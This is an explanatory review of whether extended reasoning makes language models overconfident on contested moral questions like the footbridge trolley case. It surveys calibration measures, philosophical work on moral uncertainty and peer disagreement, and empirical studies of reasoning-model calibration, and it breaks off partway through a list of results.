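# Does extended reasoning make language models overconfident about moral questions?

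## What are extended reasoning and calibration?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work through a question at length in writing before answering it. This is called extended reasoning, and it has improved their results in mathematics and programming, where a person or a program can check the answer. People also ask these models moral questions, some of which are contested, meaning that informed and careful people disagree about the answer.

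The footbridge case is a standard example. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. You are standing on a footbridge over the track, next to a large stranger. If you push him off, he will die, but his body will stop the trolley and save the five. Should you push him?

Philosophers disagree about whether to push. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from 2020, 56% of the 1,740 respondents to this question accepted or leaned towards not pushing, 22% accepted or leaned towards pushing, and 23% gave some other answer. The general public may be split more evenly. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from about 70,000 visitors to a website, and in the average country 51% chose to push. The visitors were volunteers, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the figure does not represent whole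 populations. Far more of them, 81%, would pull a lever to send the trolley onto a side track where it kills one worker. Awad and colleagues point out that the stranger's death is the means of saving the five, whereas the worker's death is a side effect, and that pushing takes physical force against a person. People who think pushing is wrong disagree about why. Kleingeld, in *Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, defends the idea that it treats the man merely as a means, against a well-known argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson that this idea cannot explain the difference between the two cases.

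A model could say only that it is wrong to push him, because that would use an innocent person as a tool. Or it could give the same verdict and add that a sizeable minority of philosophers would push him, because five deaths are worse than one, and that the two sides disagree about whether the way a death comes about matters as well as the number of deaths. A reader would learn about the disagreement only from the second answer.

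Longer reasoning might make models more likely to state their conclusions without qualification. A model that has just written two thousand words in favour of a conclusion might present it as settled. Longer reasoning might also make a model more cautious, since it leaves room for the opposing case.

Language models do sometimes give flat verdicts on contested moral questions. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put the footbridge case to five models and printed one answer from each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B called pushing "not permissible", each with a confidence of 4 out of 5. Gemini 3 Flash called it "permissible", with a confidence of 5 out of 5. None of the printed explanations mentions that people disagree. The prompt contributed to this, because it asked for a yes-or-no judgment, a confidence rating and two or three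 sentences of reasoning, and had no field for the state of the debate. Madur does not state whether reasoning was switched on for these answers, so they cannot show that reasoning made them flat.

### How a model reasons before it answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each new token depends on all the text before it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the answer also depends on that text, which is called the reasoning trace. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) splits a response into a trace $r$, an answer $a$ and a confidence $c$, and writes the confidence as the output of $\pi_\theta(c \mid x, r, a)$, where $x$ is the question and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. Because the confidence depends on the trace as well as the answer, two traces that end in the same verdict can lead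 to different confidences.

The older way to get a trace is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking for one without changing the model itself. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that large models do better on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems when a prompt leads them to write intermediate steps.

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained to write long traces without special prompting. The traces also differ in structure. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes them as non-linear, because the model tries alternatives, checks answers and abandons approaches that fail. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, can respond with or without a long trace. Qwen3 skips the trace if its response begins with an empty thinking block, so an experimenter can compare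 long and short reasoning in one model. This is a much cleaner test than comparing a reasoning model with an older chat model, because those two will differ in many other ways.

Much of the training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant method for reasoning models. In the process *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model writes several candidate solutions to a question, and a verifier, typically a program, scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm then makes solutions that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely. For DeepSeek-R1, according to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), the verifier scored the final answer and the format of the output, but not the trace. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes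 its rewards from a model of what people prefer. RLVR needs questions that something like an answer checker, a compiler or a proof checker can mark, and none of these can mark the footbridge case. Any effect RLVR has on a model's confidence about moral questions like this one would therefore have to carry over from training on other types of questions.

A reasoning budget controls how much a model may write before it answers. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) define it as the maximum number of tokens in the reasoning trace, and use four levels of roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. Commercial providers controlled reasoning in different ways when Madur ran his experiment. Anthropic took a token cap, OpenAI and Google took named effort levels, and the host that served DeepSeek and Qwen offered an on-off switch. The lowest setting for Gemini 3 Flash still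 allowed a little reasoning.

A reasoning budget is a maximum, and a model can stop far below it. Madur gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 1,024 tokens, and it used 33 on average, about a sentence or two. Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning simply switched on, used 2,639. Both count as "thinking mode" in the same experiment. If Claude's verdicts turn out steadier than Qwen's, that may just be because Claude hardly reasoned, so the number of tokens used matters more than the name of the setting.

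Outsiders also cannot always read the trace. Madur got the full text for DeepSeek and Qwen, but only summaries for GPT-5.5 and short summary-like passages for Claude. Users might therefore never see a doubt that came up in the trace and was then dropped.

### Calibration and the overconfidence gap

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to a large set of answers, about 80% of them are correct. In symbols, let $C$ be the confidence and let $Z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Perfect calibration means that

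$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C) = C.$$

The simplest measure of a departure from this is the overconfidence gap. Hiremath and Hiremath write it as a function of the reasoning budget $B$:

$$\text{OG}(B) = \text{Conf}(B) - \text{Acc}(B)$$

Here $\text{Conf}(B)$ is the average stated confidence at that budget and $\text{Acc}(B)$ is the share of answers that are right. The model is overconfident when the gap is positive and underconfident when it is negative. Longer reasoning can raise accuracy and still widen the gap if confidence rises more than accuracy does.

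Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence every time, and gets 70 right. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is $0.90 - 0.70 = 0.20$, or 20 percentage points.

Because the gap is a difference of two averages, errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose instead that the model states 90% confidence on fifty of the questions and 50% on the other fifty, and gets 35 right in each half. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, so the gap is zero, even though the model was overconfident by 20 points on the first half and underconfident by 20 points on the second.

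Expected calibration error, or ECE, avoids this. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the measure to Naeini and colleagues (2015) and uses it alongside overconfidence. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences with weights for the size of the bins:

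$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers. In the split example each half has a difference of 0.20, so the ECE is 0.20 and the error is visible again. In the original example all the answers share one bin, and ECE and the gap are both 0.20. ECE drops the sign, though, so on its own it cannot tell overconfidence from underconfidence.

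A model can have a low ECE even when its stated confidence doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* notes that a model that always states its own overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. In the running example, that model would put 70% on every answer, including the thirty wrong ones. Two other measures help distinguish such a model from one whose confidence is more informative. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. In the example, a model that always states 90% scores 0.25, one that always states 70% scores 0.21, and one that states 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones scores 0.

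Each of these formulas contains a term for whether the answer was right. The footbridge case provides no value for that term, so a moral version of calibration has to be based on something else.

### Four things that people call uncertainty

When someone claims that reasoning makes a model "more certain", they could have any of four quantities in mind.

A **stated confidence** is a number or phrase that the model gives on request. Madur used a scale of 1 to 5, while Yoon and colleagues offered ten steps from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". A 4 out of 5 does not mean an 80% chance unless the prompt defines it that way. *CALIBER* (2026) argues that confidence before thinking concerns whether the model can solve the question, while confidence after thinking concerns whether this particular answer is correct. A rise from the first to the second therefore reflects both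 the different question and any change in the model's assessment.

**Answer spread** is how a model's verdicts are distributed when it gets the same question many times, so a person who asks only once can't see it. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked four OpenAI models about the footbridge case, 100 times for each wording. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, answered No at least 97% of the time on every wording. When the prompt described the case in full, the reasoning model o3-mini answered Yes 71% of the time. Another reasoning model, o3, answered Yes 43% of the time and refused 30% of the time. The reasoning models therefore had the wider spread here, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning made models overconfident, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning because these are different models. Spread also depends on how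 much randomness the experimenter allows. Madur set it to the minimum for three of his five models and took three samples per question, which is enough to catch an unstable verdict but too few to estimate a distribution. The four-to-one split in his footbridge answers is disagreement between models, not answer spread.

**Hedging words** are expressions such as "maybe" and "I think". Yoon and colleagues note that reasoning models often write them while thinking and that other models rarely do. The number of hedges in a reasoning trace can therefore differ greatly from the number in the final answer. Hedges can also express doubt about facts rather than morality. "Perhaps he is not heavy enough to stop the trolley" is a factual doubt, and a model could write it without being uncertain whether pushing him would be right if he were heavy enough.

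**Acknowledgement of disagreement** is a statement that other people reasonably hold a different view. It describes the debate and is compatible with complete confidence in one's own view. A philosopher can be sure that pushing the man in the footbridge trolley problem is wrong and still accurately report that about a fifth of her colleagues would push him.

These can move in opposite directions. Take an invented model that gets the footbridge case 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with it on:

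| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average stated confidence | 70% | 90% |
| Verdicts | 95 don't push, 5 push | 70 don't push, 30 push |
| Hedging words per answer | 4 | 1 |
| Answers that mention the disagreement | 20 | 85 |

Reasoning made this model more certain, as measured by its stated confidence and hedging. But its verdicts also became less predictable, and it mentioned the other side four times as often. Researchers could therefore conclude that reasoning causes overconfidence or that it cures it, depending on whether they recorded only the first row or only the last.

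Something similar happens with real models on questions that have right answers. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) used more than one method to measure the confidence of models that answer questions about images. With reasoning on, confidence based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens became worse calibrated in the large majority of settings. For one model on a set of visual mathematics problems, ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Confidence based on agreement among repeated answers became better calibrated in all sixteen comparisons that had a baseline without reasoning. Whether reasoning improved or worsened the same models' calibration therefore depended on how confidence was measured. These results measure calibration error rather than the amount of doubt, and the study included no moral questions.

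## What would calibration mean for a contested moral question?

The footbridge case has no agreed answer, so a researcher who claims that reasoning made a model overconfident about it needs some other standard for how confident the model should have been. The main candidates are the true moral answer (if there is one), the split in human opinion, the confidence of experts, and the consistency of the model's own verdicts.

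The confidence at issue here is about morality. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about moral or evaluative matters rather than descriptive ones. In one of its examples, Alice can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or donate it to buy four bed nets, which would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

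Misplaced moral confidence can change what people do, even if nobody can show that the verdict was false. MacAskill and his co-authors imagine a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would restore Anne to half of her healthy welfare or cure Charlotte completely. Giving each patient half would save both, at slightly under half of their healthy welfare. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. MacAskill and his co-authors argue that she should split the drug, because this is nearly the best option on either view, while giving it all to one patient risks a serious wrong. If a model told Susan flatly that chimpanzee welfare doesn't matter, and she believed it, she would give Anne the whole vial.

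### The true moral answer

If the footbridge case has a true answer, calibration has its ordinary meaning. The term $Z$ in the definition is 1 or 0, and we don't know which. If the case has no true answer, $Z$ has no value and the definition doesn't apply.

MacAskill and colleagues say that we can't check for moral overconfidence directly by looking at how often judgments are correct, because fundamental moral truths are necessarily true. This reason seems incomplete. Arithmetic truths are necessary too, yet researchers can measure calibration on arithmetic by pooling many different problems and checking the answers. They can't do the same for contested moral questions because they have no way to check the answers.

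The authors also suggest checking calibration indirectly, by treating a change of mind as a stand-in for being proved wrong. Someone who is 99% confident in utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total welfare, but switches to egalitarianism a year later was probably overconfident.

A model allows a stricter version of this check, because it can answer the same question many times. Suppose it answers "wrong" in 60 runs out of 100 and "permissible" in the other 40, and states 90% confidence every time. At most one of these verdicts is true. If pushing the man is wrong, the model was right 60 times, and if pushing him is permissible, it was right 40 times. Either way, its overconfidence gap is at least 30 points. In general,

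$$\text{OG} \geq \text{Conf} - s,$$

where $s$ is the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. In Himmelreich's experiment, o3-mini answered Yes to the fully described footbridge case 71% of the time. Any average confidence above 71% would therefore have been too high, whichever side is right about the footbridge.

This check can show that a model is overconfident, but not that it is well calibrated. A model that gives the same verdict in all 100 runs has $s = 1$ and passes at any level of confidence, even if the verdict is false.

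### The split of human opinion

What we can infer from people's opinions about whether an act is wrong depends on how reliable the people are and on whether they made up their minds independently. If 60% think the act is wrong and 40% think it is permissible, it doesn't follow that a model should be 60% confident that it is wrong.

To see how much this matters, suppose that 100 people judge the act independently, and that each has the same chance $p$ of being right. Sixty say "wrong" and forty say "permissible". If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the act is wrong are now

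$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{60-40}.$$

The same poll can support almost any level of confidence, depending on $p$. With $p = 0.6$, the probability that the act is wrong is 99.97%. It is 69% with $p = 0.51$ and 50% with $p = 0.5$, where everyone is guessing. If people tend to get such questions wrong, with $p = 0.4$, it falls to 0.03%.

The calculation also fails if people copy each other. If sixty people took their view from one teacher and forty took theirs from another, the poll contains closer to two independent opinions than a hundred.

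This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's result about majorities. Elga (2006) applies it to arithmetic in *Reflection and Disagreement*. If you get one answer to a sum, and 99 people whom you consider equally good at arithmetic independently get another, you should become extremely confident in theirs, because you have good reason to think these people are reliable. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, makes the general point that a person's belief is evidence in the way the colour of litmus paper is, so it counts only if it reliably indicates the truth. Nobody knows $p$ for the footbridge case, and measuring it would require the missing answer key.

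Agreement with popular moral judgments is also a poor measure of moral competence. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) draw a comparison with mathematics in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and few people would call it good at mathematics.

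There is also no single human split for a model to match. More than twice as many philosophers reject pushing the man as accept it, while the website volunteers in Awad and colleagues' study divided about evenly.

Researchers can use opinion data to check how a model describes a moral debate, though they have no similar check on its confidence in its own verdict. For example, if a model writes that almost all philosophers reject pushing the man in the footbridge case, a survey can show that the claim is wrong.

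### The confidence of experts

Sometimes it makes sense to copy another person's confidence. In one of Elga's examples, a weather forecaster gives a 60% probability of rain, and someone who defers to her completely should adopt 60% as well. In his terms, you treat an advisor as an expert on a subject if, for any claim $H$ in that subject and any set of probabilities $P'$ that you think she may have,

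$$P(H \mid \text{advisor has } P') = P'(H).$$

When a forecaster says there is a 60% chance of rain, the 60% is her own confidence, not the share of forecasters who expect rain. We can check whether to trust her by counting how often it rained when she said 60%.

Even so, complete deference is rarely reasonable. Elga says that if his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy.

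Moral philosophers have no comparable track record, and they do not publish agreed confidence levels for their findings as climate scientists do. The PhilPeople survey counts how many philosophers accept or lean towards each answer, so the 56% who accept or lean towards not pushing could include many who are nearly certain or many who are hesitant.

It is also hard to choose the experts without taking a side. Elga points out that people's ethical and political views affect their opinions about which abilities make someone good at ethics. A utilitarian and a Kantian would probably choose different panels, and the panels might recommend different levels of confidence.

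Kilov and colleagues propose judging the quality of moral reasoning instead of the verdict. They assess whether a response identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, gives reasons for them, combines them into a conclusion, and recognizes what further information would help. In their first experiment, 590 members of the public compared pairs of responses to twelve published vignettes. The responses came from six models and from people without philosophical training. No model did significantly worse than the human writers on any dimension.

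The study's second experiment used new scenarios that mixed relevant and irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than humans at identifying the relevant ones. A model that overlooks relevant details probably shouldn't be very sure of its conclusion. However, the method doesn't produce a number to compare with a model's stated confidence of 90%, and ordinary members of the public judged the reasoning in the first experiment.

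### How much should disagreement lower confidence?

Disagreement about a moral question can be a reason for doubt even if it doesn't determine a specific level of confidence. MacAskill and colleagues argue that when equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people disagree about a moral issue, very high confidence in your own view is unreasonable. The other side may have intuitions, experiences or arguments that would change your mind, or one of you may be biased or have made a mistake. They add that people are overconfident in most areas where researchers can check, and that subjects who claim to be 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. This last argument is about humans, so applying it to models would require separate evidence.

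Philosophers disagree about how much you should change your opinion when someone disagrees with you. On **conciliatory** views, you should move substantially towards the other person's opinion. Elga defends one such view, the equal weight view, on which you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. He counts someone as your peer if, before working through the question, you think the two of you are equally likely to be right if you disagree.

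In Elga's argument, you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. Suppose you remain 70% confident that you are right each time. By the end you will be very confident that you have the better record, and therefore that you are the better judge. But your only evidence is that the two of you disagreed, and you could have reasoned the same way if your friend had been right every time. Elga concludes that you should have been 50% confident each time you disagreed.

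The equal weight view has exceptions for obviously absurd answers. Elga takes an example from the philosopher David Christensen, who is sympathetic to conciliation. You and a friend each work out the bill for a modest dinner, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280. You can reasonably favour your own answer, because you would have expected beforehand to be right in a disagreement where the other answer looked absurd.

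Another pair of Christensen's cases bears on extended reasoning. In one, two people add up a bill quickly in their heads and get different totals. In the other, they still get different totals after each has checked the sum carefully several times. The disagreement gives each person good evidence of their own mistake in the quick case, but much weaker evidence in the careful one. MacAskill and colleagues compare hard ethical disagreements to the quick case.

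It is plausible that a model with a long reasoning trace has checked an arithmetic answer carefully and should be more confident in it. This is much less plausible for the footbridge case, because philosophers have been checking their arguments about trolleys for decades and still disagree.

On **steadfast** views, you can sometimes keep your opinion, or most of it, when a peer disagrees. Kelly argues against the equal weight view with a case in which you and I have the same evidence, which supports a confidence of 0.2 in a hypothesis. You judge it correctly and arrive at 0.2, while I misjudge it and arrive at 0.8. On the equal weight view, we should both move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that we should make equally large revisions when only one of us made a mistake, and that the evidence should stop mattering once we have reported our opinions.

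He also describes two people who both misjudge the evidence. The evidence supports a confidence of 0.3, but one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They meet and split the difference at 0.8. According to the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable confidence, although neither started with a reasonable opinion.

But Kelly thinks we should take dissent into account. In another of his cases, a mathematician finds a sound proof, and her colleagues examine it independently and all declare it unsound. Kelly thinks she should become less certain, even though she is right. On his Total Evidence View, what we should believe depends on both the original evidence and what other people make of it.

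Kelly rejects the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a given body of evidence supports exactly one rational level of confidence in a claim. If he is right, 70% and 65% might both be reasonable responses to the arguments about the footbridge, and the target for calibration would be a range rather than a single number.

### Firm views and questions that need no hedge

Few people would accept the equal weight view if it required them to suspend judgment on every controversial issue. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness, and answers it with the example of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Ann considers Beth thoughtful and well informed. But they have discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth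 is wrong about most of this. Ann therefore doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about abortion, so she doesn't count Beth as a peer on that question and can keep her own view. Elga still thinks his view requires much more deference than most people show, since friends who mostly agree on related issues often count as peers.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls explained why such disagreements persist without assuming that one side is stupid or dishonest. He called the causes the burdens of judgment. Evidence can be complex and conflicting. People can agree about which considerations matter and still weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's life experience affects how they weigh values. In the footbridge case, someone who would push the man and someone who would not can agree that five deaths are worse than one and that it is bad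 to use a person as a tool, but disagree about which consideration matters more.

Rawls concluded that reasonable people who recognize these burdens will not use state power to impose their comprehensive doctrines on everyone else. He did not conclude that they should become sceptical about what they believe. Ann can therefore hold her view of abortion firmly and also say that Beth's disagreement is reasonable. Elga and MacAskill would add that the disagreement sometimes gives her a reason to be less sure.

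Other moral questions need no hedging. MacAskill and colleagues say that high confidence is reasonable where agreement is widespread, as it is on the claim that, other things being equal, it is wrong to kill an innocent adult. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, built a survey with 687 such cases. In one, a driver approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the street can either slow down and wait or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. If a model replied that reasonable people disagree about this, it would be creating false balance. A researcher who counted every expression of doubt as good calibration would reward that reply, so a test of moral overconfidence needs easy cases as well as contested ones.

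### Measuring the model's own consistency

Consistency is an attractive measure because a researcher can test it without deciding who is right. In *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) argue that accuracy is unsuitable for cases such as the trolley problem, which have no "correct" answer, and that a reliable model should at least give equivalent answers to equivalent questions.

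The use of entropy to measure the spread of moral verdicts goes back to Scherrer and colleagues, who adapted an existing measure called semantic entropy. They begin with the **action likelihood** $p(a \mid x)$, the total probability of all the responses that amount to choosing action $a$ in scenario $x$. They estimate it by sampling responses and counting. The **action entropy** is then

$$H = -\sum_a p(a \mid x) \log p(a \mid x).$$

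With two actions and base-2 logarithms, the entropy of the model's choices is 0 bits when it always makes the same choice and 1 bit when it makes each choice half the time.

A model's answer can also change with the wording. Scherrer and colleagues therefore put each scenario in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the options. They averaged the action likelihoods over the six forms and computed the entropy of the average, which they called the **marginal action entropy**. If a model always picks one action in half of the forms and the other action in the rest, its action entropy is 0 for each form, but its marginal action entropy is 1 bit. Testing only one wording would make this model look completely certain.

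They tested 28 models, all from before the current generation of reasoning models, on the easy cases and on 680 ambiguous ones. Most models were highly uncertain on the ambiguous cases. Seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had an average marginal action entropy of about 0.7 bits there, which corresponds roughly to an 80/20 split. (With natural logarithms, 0.7 would mean an almost even split, so it matters which base a study uses.)

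Action entropy can't distinguish a model that is uncertain which action to choose from one that declines to answer. Scherrer and colleagues instructed models not to refuse, discarded invalid answers, and entered a likelihood of 50% if a model gave no valid answer to a particular question form. A model that consistently declined to answer would therefore have looked maximally uncertain.

The measure also requires a fixed list of actions. For free-text answers, Bonagiri and colleagues gave a model paraphrases of the same question, represented the meaning of each answer numerically, and computed a score from how far apart these representations were. The score measures how similar the answers stay across paraphrases, but not whether they express doubt.

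**Normalized entropy** puts the spread on a scale from 0 to 1. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used it on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. With $K = 5$ possible verdicts, the measure is

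$$\text{NE} = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of runs that gave verdict $k$. Suppose that 12 of 15 runs blame the narrator and 3 blame the other party. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the other three verdicts contribute nothing. In natural logarithms the sum is $-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 0.500$. Dividing by $\ln 5 = 1.609$ gives 0.31.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran four models without extended reasoning 15 times on each of 200 posts. The mean score for disagreement between runs was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. A post scores at least 0.15 if even one of its 15 verdicts differs from the rest, so GPT-4.1 must have given the same verdict in all 15 runs on at least seven posts out of ten.

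Despite this near-perfect consistency, GPT-4.1's verdicts were sensitive to changes in the prompt, which repeated runs of one prompt could not have shown. When the researchers retold posts from a different narrative point of view but kept the conflict the same, 17% of its verdicts changed. When they left the posts unaltered but moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate block of standing instructions, its verdict changed on 39 of 100 posts.

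Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that a verdict is right, because the runs come from one model with one training history and are far from independent. If the model has misjudged the arguments, as Kelly's two people misjudged their evidence, more runs will mostly repeat the mistake.

Normalized entropy also depends on how many verdicts the researcher allows. The 12-to-3 split scores 0.31 with five possible verdicts but 0.72 with two, so scores from studies that allow different numbers of verdicts aren't comparable.

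**Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares two distributions, and can therefore bring human opinion back in. Let $P$ be the model's distribution of verdicts, $Q$ the human one, and $M$ the average of the two. Then

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between a model's verdicts and people's verdicts, measured in bits, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no verdict in common. Take a model that splits 80/20 on a question where people split 50/50. The average distribution is 65/35, which has an entropy of 0.934 bits. The divergence is that entropy minus half the model's entropy (0.722 bits) and half the human entropy (1 bit), which gives $0.934 - 0.361 - 0.5 = 0.073$ bits. Scherrer and colleagues used a generalized version of this measure to compare a model's answers across different wordings, not to compare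 models with people.

The table gives all three measures for different splits between two verdicts.

| Model's split | Action entropy (bits) | Normalized entropy, five options | Divergence from a 50/50 human split (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| 80/20 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 20/80 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 100/0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

None of the three distinguishes the 80/20 model from the 20/80 model, although the two models favour opposite answers. The divergence is also easy to underestimate, because a model that always takes the same side of an evenly divided question scores only 0.31 out of a possible 1.

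The divergence also has no sign, so it doesn't show by itself whether the model's answers are narrower or wider than human opinion. If people split 80/20 and the model splits 50/50, the result is again 0.07. It also measures only the verdict in each answer. A model could match an even human split exactly by choosing sides at random, and still tell every user that it was certain and that nobody disagreed.

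## Does longer reasoning cause overconfidence where answers can be checked?

Experiments on questions with right answers appear to contradict each other. Yoon and colleagues reported that six reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary models in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models are typically overconfident and become more so when they reason for longer.

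Part of the explanation is that switching reasoning on is a different change from adding more reasoning to a model that already reasons. The other part is accuracy. When a reasoning budget goes up, the overconfidence gap changes by

$$\Delta\text{OG} = \Delta\text{Conf} - \Delta\text{Acc}.$$

On the harder question sets in Mei and colleagues' experiments, models usually stated a confidence above 85%, so their confidence could rise only a little further, while their accuracy could change much more. Whether longer reasoning widens the gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends largely on whether it produces more right answers.

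### Switching reasoning on

Yoon and colleagues compare models that are more closely matched than in most comparisons. The two models in each pair come from the same family and have about 32 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 pair is the same model with its thinking mode on and off. Two of the six question sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for facts, such as which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500. Yoon and colleagues included them because long reasoning hardly changes accuracy on such questions, so better calibration can't just come from more right answers.

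On TriviaQA, the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 71.8% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129. The reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 72.7% right, with an ECE of 0.042. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two of ten confidence levels. The reasoning model used a wider range, although its confidence was rarely below 55%. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246).

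The count of 33 out of 36 is slightly too high. In the main tables, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on have identical results on all six question sets, down to the third decimal of accuracy, which looks like a copying error. The count also seems to leave out an exception in the full results. On the mathematics part of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.105, compared with 0.094 for the ordinary model.

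Neither problem affects the general pattern. A supplementary test, in which the models expressed confidence with a phrase such as "highly likely" instead of a number, has separate figures for Qwen3. Turning thinking on reduced Qwen3's ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA, while its accuracy rose by only 2.5 and 0.6 points. This is probably the cleanest evidence that extended reasoning can reduce overconfidence, because the model is the same and its accuracy hardly changed.

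But the improvement depends on how one asks for the model's confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability, such as 0.95, ECE on NonambigQA didn't improve for three of the four model pairs. For the GLM pair, it worsened from 0.217 to 0.306. The reasoning models were still better at giving their right answers more confidence than their wrong ones, but their confidence was too high overall.

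Yoon and colleagues tested which part of the reasoning helps by removing one component at a time from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and having the model answer again from each edited trace. One original trace addresses which country awards the Order of the Elephant. It suggests Denmark, goes through Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway as alternatives, and ends with fairly high but not complete confidence in Denmark. With the alternatives removed, the trace only connects the order with the Danish royal family and gives Denmark as the answer.

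| Trace given to the model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without hedging words | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.359 |

With a trace that went straight to the answer, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no trace. Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and backtracking matter most. That seems plausible, but the edit also shortened the traces and, as the Danish example shows, removed most of the hedges, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of exploring alternatives.

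They also gave three ordinary models three of these exploratory traces as examples to imitate. Calibration improved for all three models. For GLM-4, ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Models can therefore get the benefit without special training, as long as they reason in this way.

### Adding more reasoning

These benefits seem to level off around the point where a model would stop reasoning on its own. Yoon and colleagues interrupted reasoning traces at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. For the reasoning models, calibration generally improved as the trace went on. But when they added "Wait" to finished traces to make models continue, calibration didn't reliably improve further.

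Mei and colleagues tested larger budgets directly. They ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five question sets, and asked for a confidence between 0 and 100. Averaged over everything, more effort gave higher accuracy and better calibration, which is easy to miss behind the paper's headline. The results differ a lot between question sets:

- On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced ECE by 5.5%.
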